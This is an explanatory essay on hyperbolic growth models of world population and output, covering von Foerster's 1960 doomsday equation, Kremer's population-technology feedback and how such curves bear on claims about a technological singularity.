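# Hyperbolic growth models of population and the economy as precedents for singularity claims

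## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and two meanings of singularity

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises with its size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The rate rises steeply enough that the curve, extended forward, reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

Estimates of world population over the past two thousand years follow a hyperbolic curve fairly closely until about the 1960s. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) pointed out the pattern and calculated that the curve would become infinite around 2026. The economist Michael Kremer later explained it by a feedback in which more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. The economist Robin Hanson described the history of world output as a series of eras, each growing faster than the last. Since the 1960s, population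 growth has slowed sharply, and growth in world output has slowed less. Writers on artificial intelligence have nonetheless taken the long record as a precedent, arguing that if growth sped up for millennia, machines that can do research might speed it up again. Two short equations cover most of the mathematics needed to assess that argument.

### The two equations

Let N be the number of people alive and dN/dt the number added per year. The simplest assumption, usually credited to Thomas Malthus, is that births and deaths each come to a fixed share of the population. The yearly addition is then proportional to N:

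dN/dt = aN

Here a is the birth rate minus the death rate, so a = 0.02 means growth of 2% a year. The solution is the exponential curve N = N₁e^(at), where N₁ is the starting population, t is the number of years since the start and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/a, or 69 years at 1% growth and 35 years at 2%. It does not depend on N, so a population takes as long to grow from one million to two million as from one billion to two billion. An exponentially growing population eventually exceeds any given limit, but it is finite at every date.

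The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that world population grew roughly exponentially between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, doubling about every 1,900 years. If it had continued to grow at that rate, there would now be about 0.2 billion people instead of 8 billion.

Now let the growth rate itself be proportional to the population, so that cN takes the place of the constant a:

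dN/dt = cN²

The quickest way to solve this is to follow 1/N instead of N. The rate of change of 1/N is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −c. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and hits zero on some date t₀. Turning the line 1/N = c(t₀ − t) upside down gives the hyperbola

N = K/(t₀ − t), with K = 1/c.

At t₀ the denominator is zero and N is infinite. The growth rate on this curve is 1 divided by the number of years left until t₀, so a population growing at 1% a year is 100 years from t₀, and one growing at 2% is 50 years away.

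With K = 100, the population is 1 unit a hundred years before t₀. The table compares it with an exponential population that starts from the same point and also doubles in the first fifty years.

| Years before t₀ | Hyperbolic population | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year | Exponential population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 2.8 |
| 12.5 | 8 | 8% | 3.4 |
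| 1 | 100 | 100% | 3.9 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 4 |

The hyperbolic population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Its doublings take 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 100 years.

The two curves differ just as much further back in time. Four hundred years before t₀, the hyperbolic population is a quarter of a unit, while the exponential one is a sixty-fourth. Ten thousand years before t₀, the hyperbolic population is a hundredth of a unit and growing at 0.01% a year, while the exponential one is a decimal with about sixty zeros after the point. The hyperbola's long, nearly flat past fits the human record, in which millennia of barely perceptible growth precede a few centuries of rapid growth. No single exponential can match both periods.

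Biologists had usually assumed that a population's growth rate falls as the population grows. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that crowding has this effect among fruit flies or bacteria, whose numbers follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. They proposed that people differ because they communicate and can cooperate against nature, so a larger population may do better per head.

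### Any positive exponent will do

Nothing obliges the growth rate to rise in exact proportion to N. A more general equation allows it to rise as some power of N:

dN/dt = cN^(1+s)

The growth rate is now cN^s. Setting s = 0 gives back exponential growth, and s = 1 gives the hyperbola in the table. A negative s means growth slower than exponential; at s = −1 the population simply adds the same number of people each year. For any positive s the earlier method works again with N^(−s) in place of 1/N, since N^(−s) also falls in a straight line to zero, and the result is

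N = [sc(t₀ − t)]^(−1/s).

This too is infinite at t₀. The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive power, however small, is enough to produce a singularity. They also point out that t₀ depends on the initial population, so a plague that halved N would delay it.

The time remaining until the singularity equals 1/(s × the current growth rate). For a population now growing at 1% a year, that is 100 years if s = 1, 200 years if s = 0.5 and 1,000 years if s = 0.1. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one when s = 1, about 71% as long when s = 0.5 and about 93% as long when s = 0.1. With a small s and rough data, several doublings could pass before anyone could distinguish the curve from an exponential.

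The word "hyperbolic" has a narrow use, for s = 1 only, and a broad one, for every s above 0. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), David Roodman, who modelled long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, objected to switching between the two. He argued that evidence against s = 1 is only evidence against one speed of acceleration, and that a curve with s = 0.5 still ends in a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, which makes the broad sense more useful.

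The general equation does not cover every kind of growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord considers growth at the rate dN/dt = N log N, where the percentage rate rises only with the logarithm of size. N eventually exceeds every exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero, yet it stays finite on every date. Ord tests for a singularity by adding up the time N takes to make each further small gain, all the way to infinity. There is a singularity if the sum is finite, but for N log N the sum is infinite. The percentage growth rate can therefore rise without limit and never produce a singularity, though this cannot happen in a model built from powers of N.

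### Telling the curves apart on a graph

On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, where 1, 10 and 100 are equally far apart, an exponential is a straight line and a hyperbola bends upwards. To straighten the hyperbola one has to stretch the horizontal axis as well and measure it in years remaining before t₀. Taking logarithms of N = K/(t₀ − t) gives

log N = log K − log(t₀ − t),

a straight line with slope −1. In terms of the table, each halving of the time left is one equal step along the horizontal axis, and each doubling of the population is one equal step up. For other values of s the slope is −1/s.

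One must choose t₀ before drawing the horizontal axis, but t₀ is the quantity in question. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population against the time left before 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and all three versions captured the later acceleration. According to Yakovenko, the fitted exponent for N changed from −0.88 to −1.01 to −1.14 as the date changed. A straight line on such a graph is therefore decent evidence of acceleration but poor evidence for a particular date. Yakovenko prefers to plot 1/N against calendar time, a common practice in physics, because a hyperbola then becomes a falling straight line that reaches zero at t₀. The line is straight only if s = 1.

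The double logarithmic scale also makes the fit look better than it is. It gives the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years before t₀ the same width as the period from 100 to 10 years before t₀. On Roodman's version of the graph, which shows world output, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle ripples on a line, although his own statistical tests showed that nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast for the model.

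Another option is to plot the doubling time itself. Under hyperbolic growth, it falls to zero at t₀, and in the numerical example it is always half the time remaining until t₀. In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander plotted the world economy's doubling time against the years remaining before 2020, a date he chose for convenience.

### The technological singularity

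In discussions of AI, "singularity" usually refers instead to a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technical change extremely fast. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958 when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. He called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". No quantity in his definition becomes infinite. He even wrote of an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth stays finite at every date.

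Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term. They include accelerating change, an intelligence explosion in which machines design better machines, and a horizon past which prediction fails. Only one of the nine, infinite progress in finite time, is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Sandberg wrote that few if any people find it plausible. He also complained that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because the meanings share a word. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, the term is used inconsistently and AI alignment researchers have largely dropped it.

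Neither kind of singularity requires the other. The 1960 population equation has a singular date but does not involve machines. Sandberg describes a model in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises linearly from a very low level. Neither accelerates, but the world could change abruptly once machine ability crosses the narrow human range. An argument from a hyperbolic fit to a technological singularity therefore also needs a reason to think that further growth along the curve would come from intelligent machines.

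### When an equation goes to infinity

Physicists often meet infinities of this sort and seldom take them literally. The standard equations for a coin spinning down on a table predict that its wobble will speed up without limit in a finite time, but a real coin stops. In certain crystals, a measure of electrical response rises towards infinity as the temperature nears a critical value, at which the crystal changes phase. Physicists usually infer that some assumption that was harmless at moderate values will fail before the date of the singularity. Johansen and Sornette accordingly interpret a singularity as the sign of an approaching change of regime.

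One suspect assumption in dN/dt = cN² is that growth feeds back instantly. Children need decades to grow up, and inventions take time to spread. Suppose the population in the table responded only once every 25 years, each time adding 25 years' worth of growth at the rate set by its size at the start of the step. On the date when the smooth curve is infinite, this population is 3.7 units. It reaches 19 units 50 years after that date and about 3,200 after 100 years, so the delay removes the infinity but only postpones the explosion. Ord proves that no singularity can occur if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop has a lower limit, however much each round adds. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports the same contrast between its continuous and stepwise equations.

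The formula for the growth rate is another possible source of the singularity. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, derive exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth from one equation in which the growth rate is proportional to e^(bN), where N is the population. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If bN is small, e^(bN) is close to 1 + bN, and the equation yields a logistic curve for negative b and a curve that ends as a hyperbola for positive b. They correctly warn that this approximation breaks down as N rises near the singular date. However, the full formula does not remove the singularity, because for positive b, e^(bN) is larger than 1 + bN and the population reaches infinity sooner. Only something outside the equation can stop the growth, such as a shortage of some resource or a change in how many children people want.

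Economists have tended to be less tolerant of such models. The growth theorist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". According to Sandberg, some theorists go further and reject any equation that lets knowledge become infinite in finite time, which leaves them with exponential growth. He thinks this too strict, since a model can describe present and near-future growth well and still fail later. That seems right, but it also means that a hyperbola's good fit to the past does not show how long the fit will last, or whether it has already ended.

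Garfinkel asks whether, over the next few centuries, economic growth will stay steady, rise radically or sink back towards zero. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judges in *A note on historical economic growth* that the historical data are a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration. Even if growth did accelerate, with s above zero for most of history, that is evidence of future acceleration only if whatever kept s above zero is still at work, or if something else, such as AI, can take its place.

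## The 1960 doomsday equation fitted to population counts

In November 1960, the physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two University of Illinois colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They derived a hyperbolic equation from an assumption about human cooperation, fitted it to about two thousand years of population estimates, and calculated the date when the fitted curve becomes infinite.

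### People as a coalition against nature

Von Foerster and colleagues began with a population in an imaginary paradise with no hazards, food shortages or harmful competition. The birth rate minus the death rate, which they called the productivity a, is then constant, so the population grows exponentially.

Outside paradise, biologists usually let productivity fall as the population grows:

a = a₀ − a₁N

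This gives the logistic curve, in which the population levels off at N = a₀/a₁, where productivity is zero. The authors accepted that in most species the extra competition in a larger population outweighs the advantage of finding mates more easily.

Their case for treating people differently came from game theory. Creatures that communicate poorly are like the players in a many-sided game in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Creatures that communicate well can form coalitions. If the coalitions keep merging until everyone belongs to one, only two players remain, humanity and nature. A bigger coalition may be more versatile, so its members suffer less from natural hazards and live better than they could in the wild. Productivity would then rise with N:

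a = a₀N^(1/k)

The authors estimated a₀ and k from the data. They also assumed that productivity reflected the standard of living, so a better-off population would grow faster. This assumption later failed as families in rich countries became smaller.

Putting this productivity into dN/dt = aN gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), the general hyperbolic equation with s = 1/k. If τ is the time left, t₀ − t, the solution is

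N = K/τ^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The paper calls t₀ "doomsday" and τ "dooms-time". It follows from the equation that the growth rate at any moment is k/τ, and that the population takes a time of (1 − p^(−1/k))τ to multiply by p.

### The fit

To test the equation, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 from encyclopedias, almanacs and the statistical publications of the League of Nations and the United Nations. They threw out figures that seemed to copy one another, since a copied figure would count twice, and they left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. They then used the method of least squares, which finds the constants that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. It gave

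t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7% (root mean square deviation), which is small for a curve that rises about thirtyfold over the period.

At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained until the equation's doomsday date of November 13, 2026. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a predicted population of 2.8 billion. The actual population was roughly 3 billion, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), so the prediction was about 7% too low.

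| Start of year | Years left | Population by the formula | Growth rate, per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,027 | 95 million | 0.05% | 1,020 years |
| 1000 | 1,027 | 187 million | 0.1% | 517 years |
| 1800 | 227 | 833 million | 0.4% | 114 years |
| 1900 | 127 | 1.5 billion | 0.8% | 64 years |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 34 years |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | 14 years |
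| 2020 | 7 | 27 billion | 14% | 3.5 years |

The doubling times in the table differ from those in the paper because the paper contains an error. With p = 2 and k = 0.99, the paper's formula gives a doubling time of 0.50τ, but the printed value is 0.445τ. The printed value of a₀, 5.5 × 10⁻¹², is also wrong. It follows only if k is rounded to 1 in the exponent; with k = 0.99, a₀ is 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the date. Shendruk (2026) seems to repeat the wrong doubling time in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, which has the population of 1960 doubling about every 30 years. This matches the printed 0.445τ, but the corrected figure is 34 years.

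The exponent was larger than the authors had expected. They had introduced productivity as a "weak function" of population, but with k = 0.99 the growth rate is proportional to N^1.01, so doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate.

The fit is a weak test of the coalition theory, because anything that makes the growth rate rise in proportion to population produces the same curve, whether it is communication, invention or medicine. The authors had no measure of communication and pointed only to the growth of cities, social organisation and mass media. They partly conceded the point when they wrote that the formula describes the recorded figures adequately even without the reasoning behind it. The margin of 5.5 years covers only scatter in the estimates. It assumes that a hyperbola is the right curve and will remain so until t₀.

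### Charlemagne's forecast and Adam's birthday

To support their date, the authors claimed that Charlemagne, with their equation and the population figures of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years.

Much of the forecast's apparent improvement comes from the shape of the curve. With k close to 1, the time left is roughly K/N, so a 20% error in the population produces an error of about 20% in the time left. That would be 240 years for Charlemagne, who lived about 1,200 years before 2026, and 44 years for Napoleon, who lived about 220 years before it. As a share of the time remaining, the claimed errors are about 25% for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about 15% for Napoleon and the authors. The forecast did improve, but by much less than the fall in error from 300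 years to 10 suggests.

Doomsday had not happened, so accuracy here can only mean agreement with the 1960 fit. If population figures up to 1600 and figures up to 1958 give similar dates, one curve probably describes both periods. This is evidence about past growth, but it leaves open whether population will stay on the curve in the next century.

The authors also wrote that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, counting in calendar years from the time of Christ. Counted in doublings of the population, the extrapolation is far larger. The curve doubles not quite five times between the year 0 and 1960. After 1960, it doubles about 16 more times by the point when each person has a single square yard of land, about nine hours before t₀, and then infinitely many times in those nine hours.

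They also ran the formula backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and perhaps 15,000 twelve million years ago, when the only candidates for people were apes known from fossils in Tuscany. It gives a population of one, a hypothetical "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time thought the universe was about 24 billion years old. The date is so early because the formula's growth rate is proportional to population. When the population is tiny, growth is almost zero, and going from one person to two takes roughly 100 billion years.

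The authors remarked that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. Everyone already knew enough about the remote past to reject the formula's answer. In 1960 no one knew as much about the 2020s, so an equally unsuitable use of the formula could pass for a forecast.

### "Squeezed to death"

The paper's last pages divide writers on population into optimists, who welcomed more voters, more devoted souls and more customers for baby goods, and pessimists, who expected exhausted resources and a poisoned biosphere. On food, the authors sided with the optimists. Recorded populations had stayed near one smooth curve through several technological revolutions, which suggested to them that people had always found the technology to feed themselves. They expected this "principle of adequate technology" to hold for at least three more generations. Two dozen estimates across two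 thousand years are too few to show most famines, so the evidence for the principle was weaker than they made it sound. They concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

If technology keeps defeating hunger and disease, people must stop population growth themselves. The authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population at a set level as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought keeping to a level mattered more than which level was chosen. For N to stay constant, productivity must be zero, meaning that births equal deaths. Since nobody was trying to shorten lives, the control had to act on fertility. They calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family, and that the task would become harder each year as the gap between births and deaths widened.

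They left open how to bring this about. They noted that others had suggested legislation, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and the loss of tax deductions. They added emigration into space, but regretted that the travellers could never be allowed to return. The physicist Keay, in *Future Of The Human Race*, a newspaper article of October 1961, recalled a calculation by Sir Charles Darwin that 80,000 people would have to leave every day just to keep the world's population level.

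### How much of it was a joke

The date made the paper famous. Science News published *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) within weeks, and the cartoonist Walt Kelly put doomsday into his comic strip *Pogo*. Readers have disagreed ever since about how seriously the authors meant it.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of day was a joke. The margin of error, 5.5 years in either direction, runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032 and is too wide to support a specific day. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), an excerpt from a news report in *Science*, cites a 1960 *New York Times* account that von Foerster looked for a suitable date near the middle of that range and found a Friday the thirteenth. The middle of the range, 2026.87, falls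 in mid-November.

When the paper came out, TIME reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* that von Foerster did not believe the forecast and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble ahead for any population growing at an accelerating rate.

The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found that he and his coauthors had revised their wording for effect. They had originally planned for humanity to "choke" to death, but changed this to "be squeezed", which is funnier and easier to picture. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician in Austria, defended the paper in print without ever admitting that any of it was in fun. When *Science* sent him a letter it planned to publish, he took it for an attack and wrote a withering rebuttal. He learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke and hurriedly revised his reply.

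Von Foerster wrote about human demography again after defending the paper, in *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future*, a report his laboratory issued in 1966. MacEachern is not quite right that he never returned to the subject.

MacEachern also asks whether the peoplo-stat was supposed to mean better birth control or coercion, a live issue at a time when some writers wanted to license childbirth or cut off foreign aid. The archive includes a relevant letter to von Foerster, sent in November 1960 by a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *TIME*. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that doctors offered women only half-safe contraception, and that overpopulation would soon come under control if women could have just the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what little influence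 he had. MacEachern finds the exchange compelling but does not think it settles what the paper was for. It does show a sympathy that is hard to detect in the paper, where the proposed measures are mostly laws and taxes.

Rocha (2026) discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he reports that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek demonstration of how hopeless it is to apply a fixed model to a system that adapts. Extrapolation from the past was bound to fail, on this account, because people would respond to their own numbers. Rocha was answering the economist Javier Birchenall, who had written in *Science* in 2026 that the equation's failure is a warning against extrapolating from exceptional historical circumstances, a warning that Rocha says von Foerster himself intended.

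Rocha's testimony deserves weight, but it comes from conversations long after the event and fits only part of the text. The authors did argue that people can regulate their numbers deliberately, and Rocha says von Foerster wanted them to do so before finite resources forced them to. Yet the authors also extrapolated the principle of adequate technology for three more generations "with considerable confidence", and they would hardly have needed two thousand years of carefully screened data just to show that extrapolation fails. Most likely, they meant the curve and the advice about fertility seriously, and the exact date and the image of people being squeezed to death as showmanship. MacEachern similarly describes the paper as serious analysis presented theatrically, and he told Gibbs that he doubts the authors expected humanity to end on that date.

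Cohen also criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, in which fertility depends only on N, but the paper ends with a plea for people to make that choice. Von Foerster and his coauthors did not foresee that hundreds of millions of couples would make it without a peoplo-stat.

### The argument with the demographers

*Science* printed the first letters, from Robertson, Bond and Cronkite, Hutton, Howland, and Shinbrot, on 24 March 1961, with a reply from von Foerster and colleagues in the same issue. More letters and replies followed until the spring of 1962. According to the report excerpted by Slashdot, demographers resented what they saw as a provocation by outsiders and pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy.

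The objection is sound, and it shows that the curve must fail before t₀. The true limit is even stricter, because only women bear children and girls have to grow up first. But the formula's doubling time does not drop below nine months until about a year and a half before t₀, when it gives a population of about 120 billion, so the objection gives no reason to worry less about overcrowding.

Keay raised a better objection, that the equation ignores the 15 to 20 years people need to become parents. He thought this would postpone doomsday only slightly. But the delay matters much earlier than the nine months of pregnancy do, because the formula's doubling time falls below 20 years in 1987, four decades before doomsday. From then on, the population would have to double in less time than children take to become parents, which is possible only with very large families.

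Such objections reflected a difference of method. Since the 1930s demographers had thought it necessary to treat births, deaths and migration separately. The doomsday equation uses a single growth rate that depends only on the total population. It therefore cannot distinguish growth caused by falling death rates, which can fall only so far, from growth caused by larger families. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought the simplification was justified because averages over several generations would smooth out differences between individuals and ages.

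The demographer Ansley Coale wrote in June 1961 that most demographers had taken the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The authors' reply was several times the length of his letter. Demographers had shown similar impatience before. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* reports that they devoted a dinner session at the 1949 meeting of the Population Association of America to criticizing Osborn and Vogt, two writers who blamed population growth for ruining the environment.

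In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn dismissed the forecast in *Science*. He thought the published letters had made a full discussion unnecessary, and he predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The authors published their reply on 13 April 1962, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*.

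Demographers distinguish projections from forecasts. A projection is a calculation of how many people there will be if birth and death rates follow a stated course, and it is correct if the arithmetic is correct. A forecast is a claim that the rates will follow that course, so events can refute it. Official statisticians generally publish projections, which aren't proved wrong when the rates change, although people who use the figures tend to treat them as forecasts.

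The doomsday paper is partly a projection and partly a prediction. Its subtitle is conditional, since population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", and the final pages urge readers to keep that condition from being met. No later population count could refute a projection of this kind. But the authors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they cited Charlemagne and Napoleon as evidence that their method was reliable. Those claims can be tested against later counts, and Dorn expected them to fail at once. But the formula's figures stayed fairly close to the actual population through the 1980s, and MacEachern told Gibbs that they began to go wrong only around 1993.

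## Kremer's theory of why growth rises with population

Von Foerster and his coauthors assumed that a larger population grows faster, then measured how much faster. Their coalition theory offered a reason for this but left out farms, tools and incomes. The economist Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), derived the same curve from two economic assumptions: more people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people. Together, these assumptions form the population-technology feedback.

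### Malthus, Boserup and the number of inventors

Kremer borrowed Malthus's account of how technology raises population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. Under these Malthusian conditions, when an invention raises output, the population grows until income per person has fallen back to its old level.

Kuznets (1967), in *Population and Economic Growth*, observed that 175 years of history had contradicted Malthus's expectation that invention would help little. He asked why, if people had created modern technology, larger numbers of them should achieve less than smaller numbers had. A larger population, he argued, would include more creators of "new knowledge and inventions". But he also warned that "historical association is a treacherous guide to invariant relations", and that rapid population growth might hold back countries that were still poor.

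The economist Julian Simon argued the case more combatively in books that Kremer cites. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource*, he traces the idea to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that one "ingenious curious man" is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. The inventors Simon describes are mostly not scientists, which matters for Kremer's theory because it counts everyone alive as a possible inventor. One example is a professional drywaller in Illinois who bought a hand-cranked machine for lifting ceiling panels and fitted it with a motor.

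Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, argued that farming communities improve their methods from within, because population pressure forces them to adopt new techniques when the old ones can no longer support them. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee combined her idea with Malthus's in a model where growth accelerates. Kremer's simple model closely resembles Lee's, but he attributed invention to the number of people rather than to need. He argued that if need drove invention, rising incomes should have weakened the effort to invent, yet incomes and the pace of invention rose together. This objection is strongest for the past two centuries, because income does not rise in Kremer's own simple model.

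### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Population size matters so much because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once at no extra cost. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, contrasts a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but the program has to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on equipment per person rather than total equipment.

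If one person in a million makes a useful discovery each year, a world of 10 million people gets ten discoveries a year, and a world of a billion gets a thousand. Because ideas are nonrival, each person in the larger world can use all thousand. If ideas were like computers, the larger world would have to share them among a hundred times as many people and would be no better off.

By the early 1990s, several leading models of economic growth implied that a higher population speeds up technical change. According to Kremer, economists usually dismissed this implication as an embarrassment because it seemed to conflict with the evidence. He proposed taking it seriously and applying it to all of human history.

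### The simple model

Let p be the population, A the level of technology and T the amount of land. Total output Y is

Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

Land does not change, so Kremer sets T = 1, which leaves Y = A·p^α. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly the gain in output from each extra worker shrinks when land is fixed. If α = 2/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so income per head falls by 21%.

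Dividing output by population gives income per head:

y = A·p^(α−1)

Kremer assumes that population grows when y is above some steady level ȳ and shrinks when y is below it. This level need not be bare physical subsistence, because it also depends on how many children people choose to have. In the simple model population adjusts at once, so y always equals ȳ. He later drops this assumption to explain falling birth rates. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for p gives the population that a given technology can support:

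p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3 the exponent is 3, so a doubling of A supports eight times as many people at the same income.

Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by a given percentage. The growth rate of technology is then

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. In a footnote Kremer credits the same reasoning to Ted Baxter, a character in *The Mary Tyler Moore Show*, who wanted six children because one of them might find the answer to overpopulation.

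It remains to join the two halves. Since ȳ is constant, the formula for p implies that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, in percentage terms. Therefore

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = cN² with c = g/(1−α). Doubling the population doubles the number of inventors, which doubles the growth rate of technology and therefore of population. Starting from a population p₀, the curve reaches infinity after (1−α)/(g·p₀) years. Kremer notes that only the demographic transition prevents this. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially.

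The 1960 fit gives a rough value for g. The population on that curve grows by a little over 0.5% a year for each billion people alive. With α = 2/3, technology needs to improve only a third as fast, at just under 0.2% a year per billion people. A world of 200 million people would improve its technology by about 0.04% a year, or 4% in a century, which is too slow for most people to notice in a lifetime.

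Von Foerster and his colleagues expected members of a growing coalition to live better and therefore multiply faster. In Kremer's simple model, ten thousand years of invention makes the population far larger but does not raise living standards.

### Belgium, Zaire and the effect of poverty

In Kremer's theory, more people produce more inventions, but populous countries have not outgrown small ones, since countries can also use inventions made elsewhere. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgians can use technology from all over the world, and they have the education and institutions to put it to work. The relevant population is everyone whose inventions can reach a country, even after a very long delay. Jones makes the same point about Luxembourg and Singapore, whose growth does not depend only on their own researchers.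 For most purposes, then, the theory applies to the world as a whole. Population differences should lead to different rates of progress only between societies that had no contact at all, and Kremer uses such societies to test the theory.

A government gains little by raising its own birth rate to get more inventions, since its citizens can use what people elsewhere invent. Kremer says explicitly that his model is not a case for a larger population. The model leaves out exhaustible resources and any final limit on technology, either of which could make a larger population poorer.

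China and India are harder to explain, because they had enormous populations for centuries but did not lead the industrial revolution. Simon's chapter attributes their low output of ideas in recent times to poverty, which limits education, and their earlier lag to government. He relies on David Hume, who thought that Europe's many independent states had checked the power of rulers, while China was a single vast empire. In Kremer's terms, institutions change g. Kremer accepts that differences in g can outweigh differences in population between countries or over short periods. Over the long run they average out, provided that g does not depend on population. Hume's example casts some doubt on that condition if large populations tend to end up under a single ruler.

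Kremer deals with poverty directly by letting research productivity rise with income, so that g is proportional to y^δ for some positive δ. Consider a sudden increase in population with technology unchanged, perhaps because people start to want more children. There are more potential inventors, but each is poorer and less productive. Total research is proportional to p·y^δ, which at a fixed level of technology is proportional to

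p^(1−(1−α)δ)

A larger population therefore slows invention only if δ is greater than 1/(1−α). If α = 2/3, this threshold is 3, so a person's chance of inventing something would have to rise faster than the cube of income. When the population doubles and income per head falls by 21%, total research rises by 59% if δ = 1, stays the same if δ = 3, and falls by 21% if δ = 4. Setting α = 2/3 makes the threshold fairly low because it gives land a third of output. Kremer calls this share generous, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies produce more than food. When he adds capital and gives land only a tenth of output, the threshold rises to 7.

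Growth would still accelerate in the long run even if δ were above the threshold. Over centuries, population grows because technology has improved, and it grows just enough to bring income back to ȳ. Each person is then as productive at research as before, and more people are doing it. Population growth makes people poorer than before only when it comes ahead of invention, as in a baby boom.

Kremer's theory is hard to test on short periods of history because plagues and baby booms move population and income in opposite directions, which can hide the effect of population size on invention. In Lee's model, this problem affects even population swings that last 500 years.

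### Jones's objection

The equation (dA/dt)/A = g·p has an awkward consequence for the modern world. Population and the number of researchers rose greatly after the Second World War, so technology should have improved at an ever faster rate. In the rich countries it did not. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this evidence contradicts many of the growth models then in use, and he proposed a modified one. Kremer, who had read an unpublished version from 1992, adopted its more general research equation:

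dA/dt = g·p·A^φ

The exponent φ measures how past inventions affect the search for new ones. If φ = 1, each invention raises technology by the same percentage, as in Kremer's simple model. If φ = 0, each adds the same absolute amount, so the percentage gain shrinks as technology advances. Between these values, past inventions help later inventors, but not enough to keep the percentage gain constant. If φ is negative, past inventions make the same absolute gain harder to achieve. Simon's chapter describes both the help and the hindrance, noting that people 10,000 years ago had little knowledge to build on but nearly everything left to discover.

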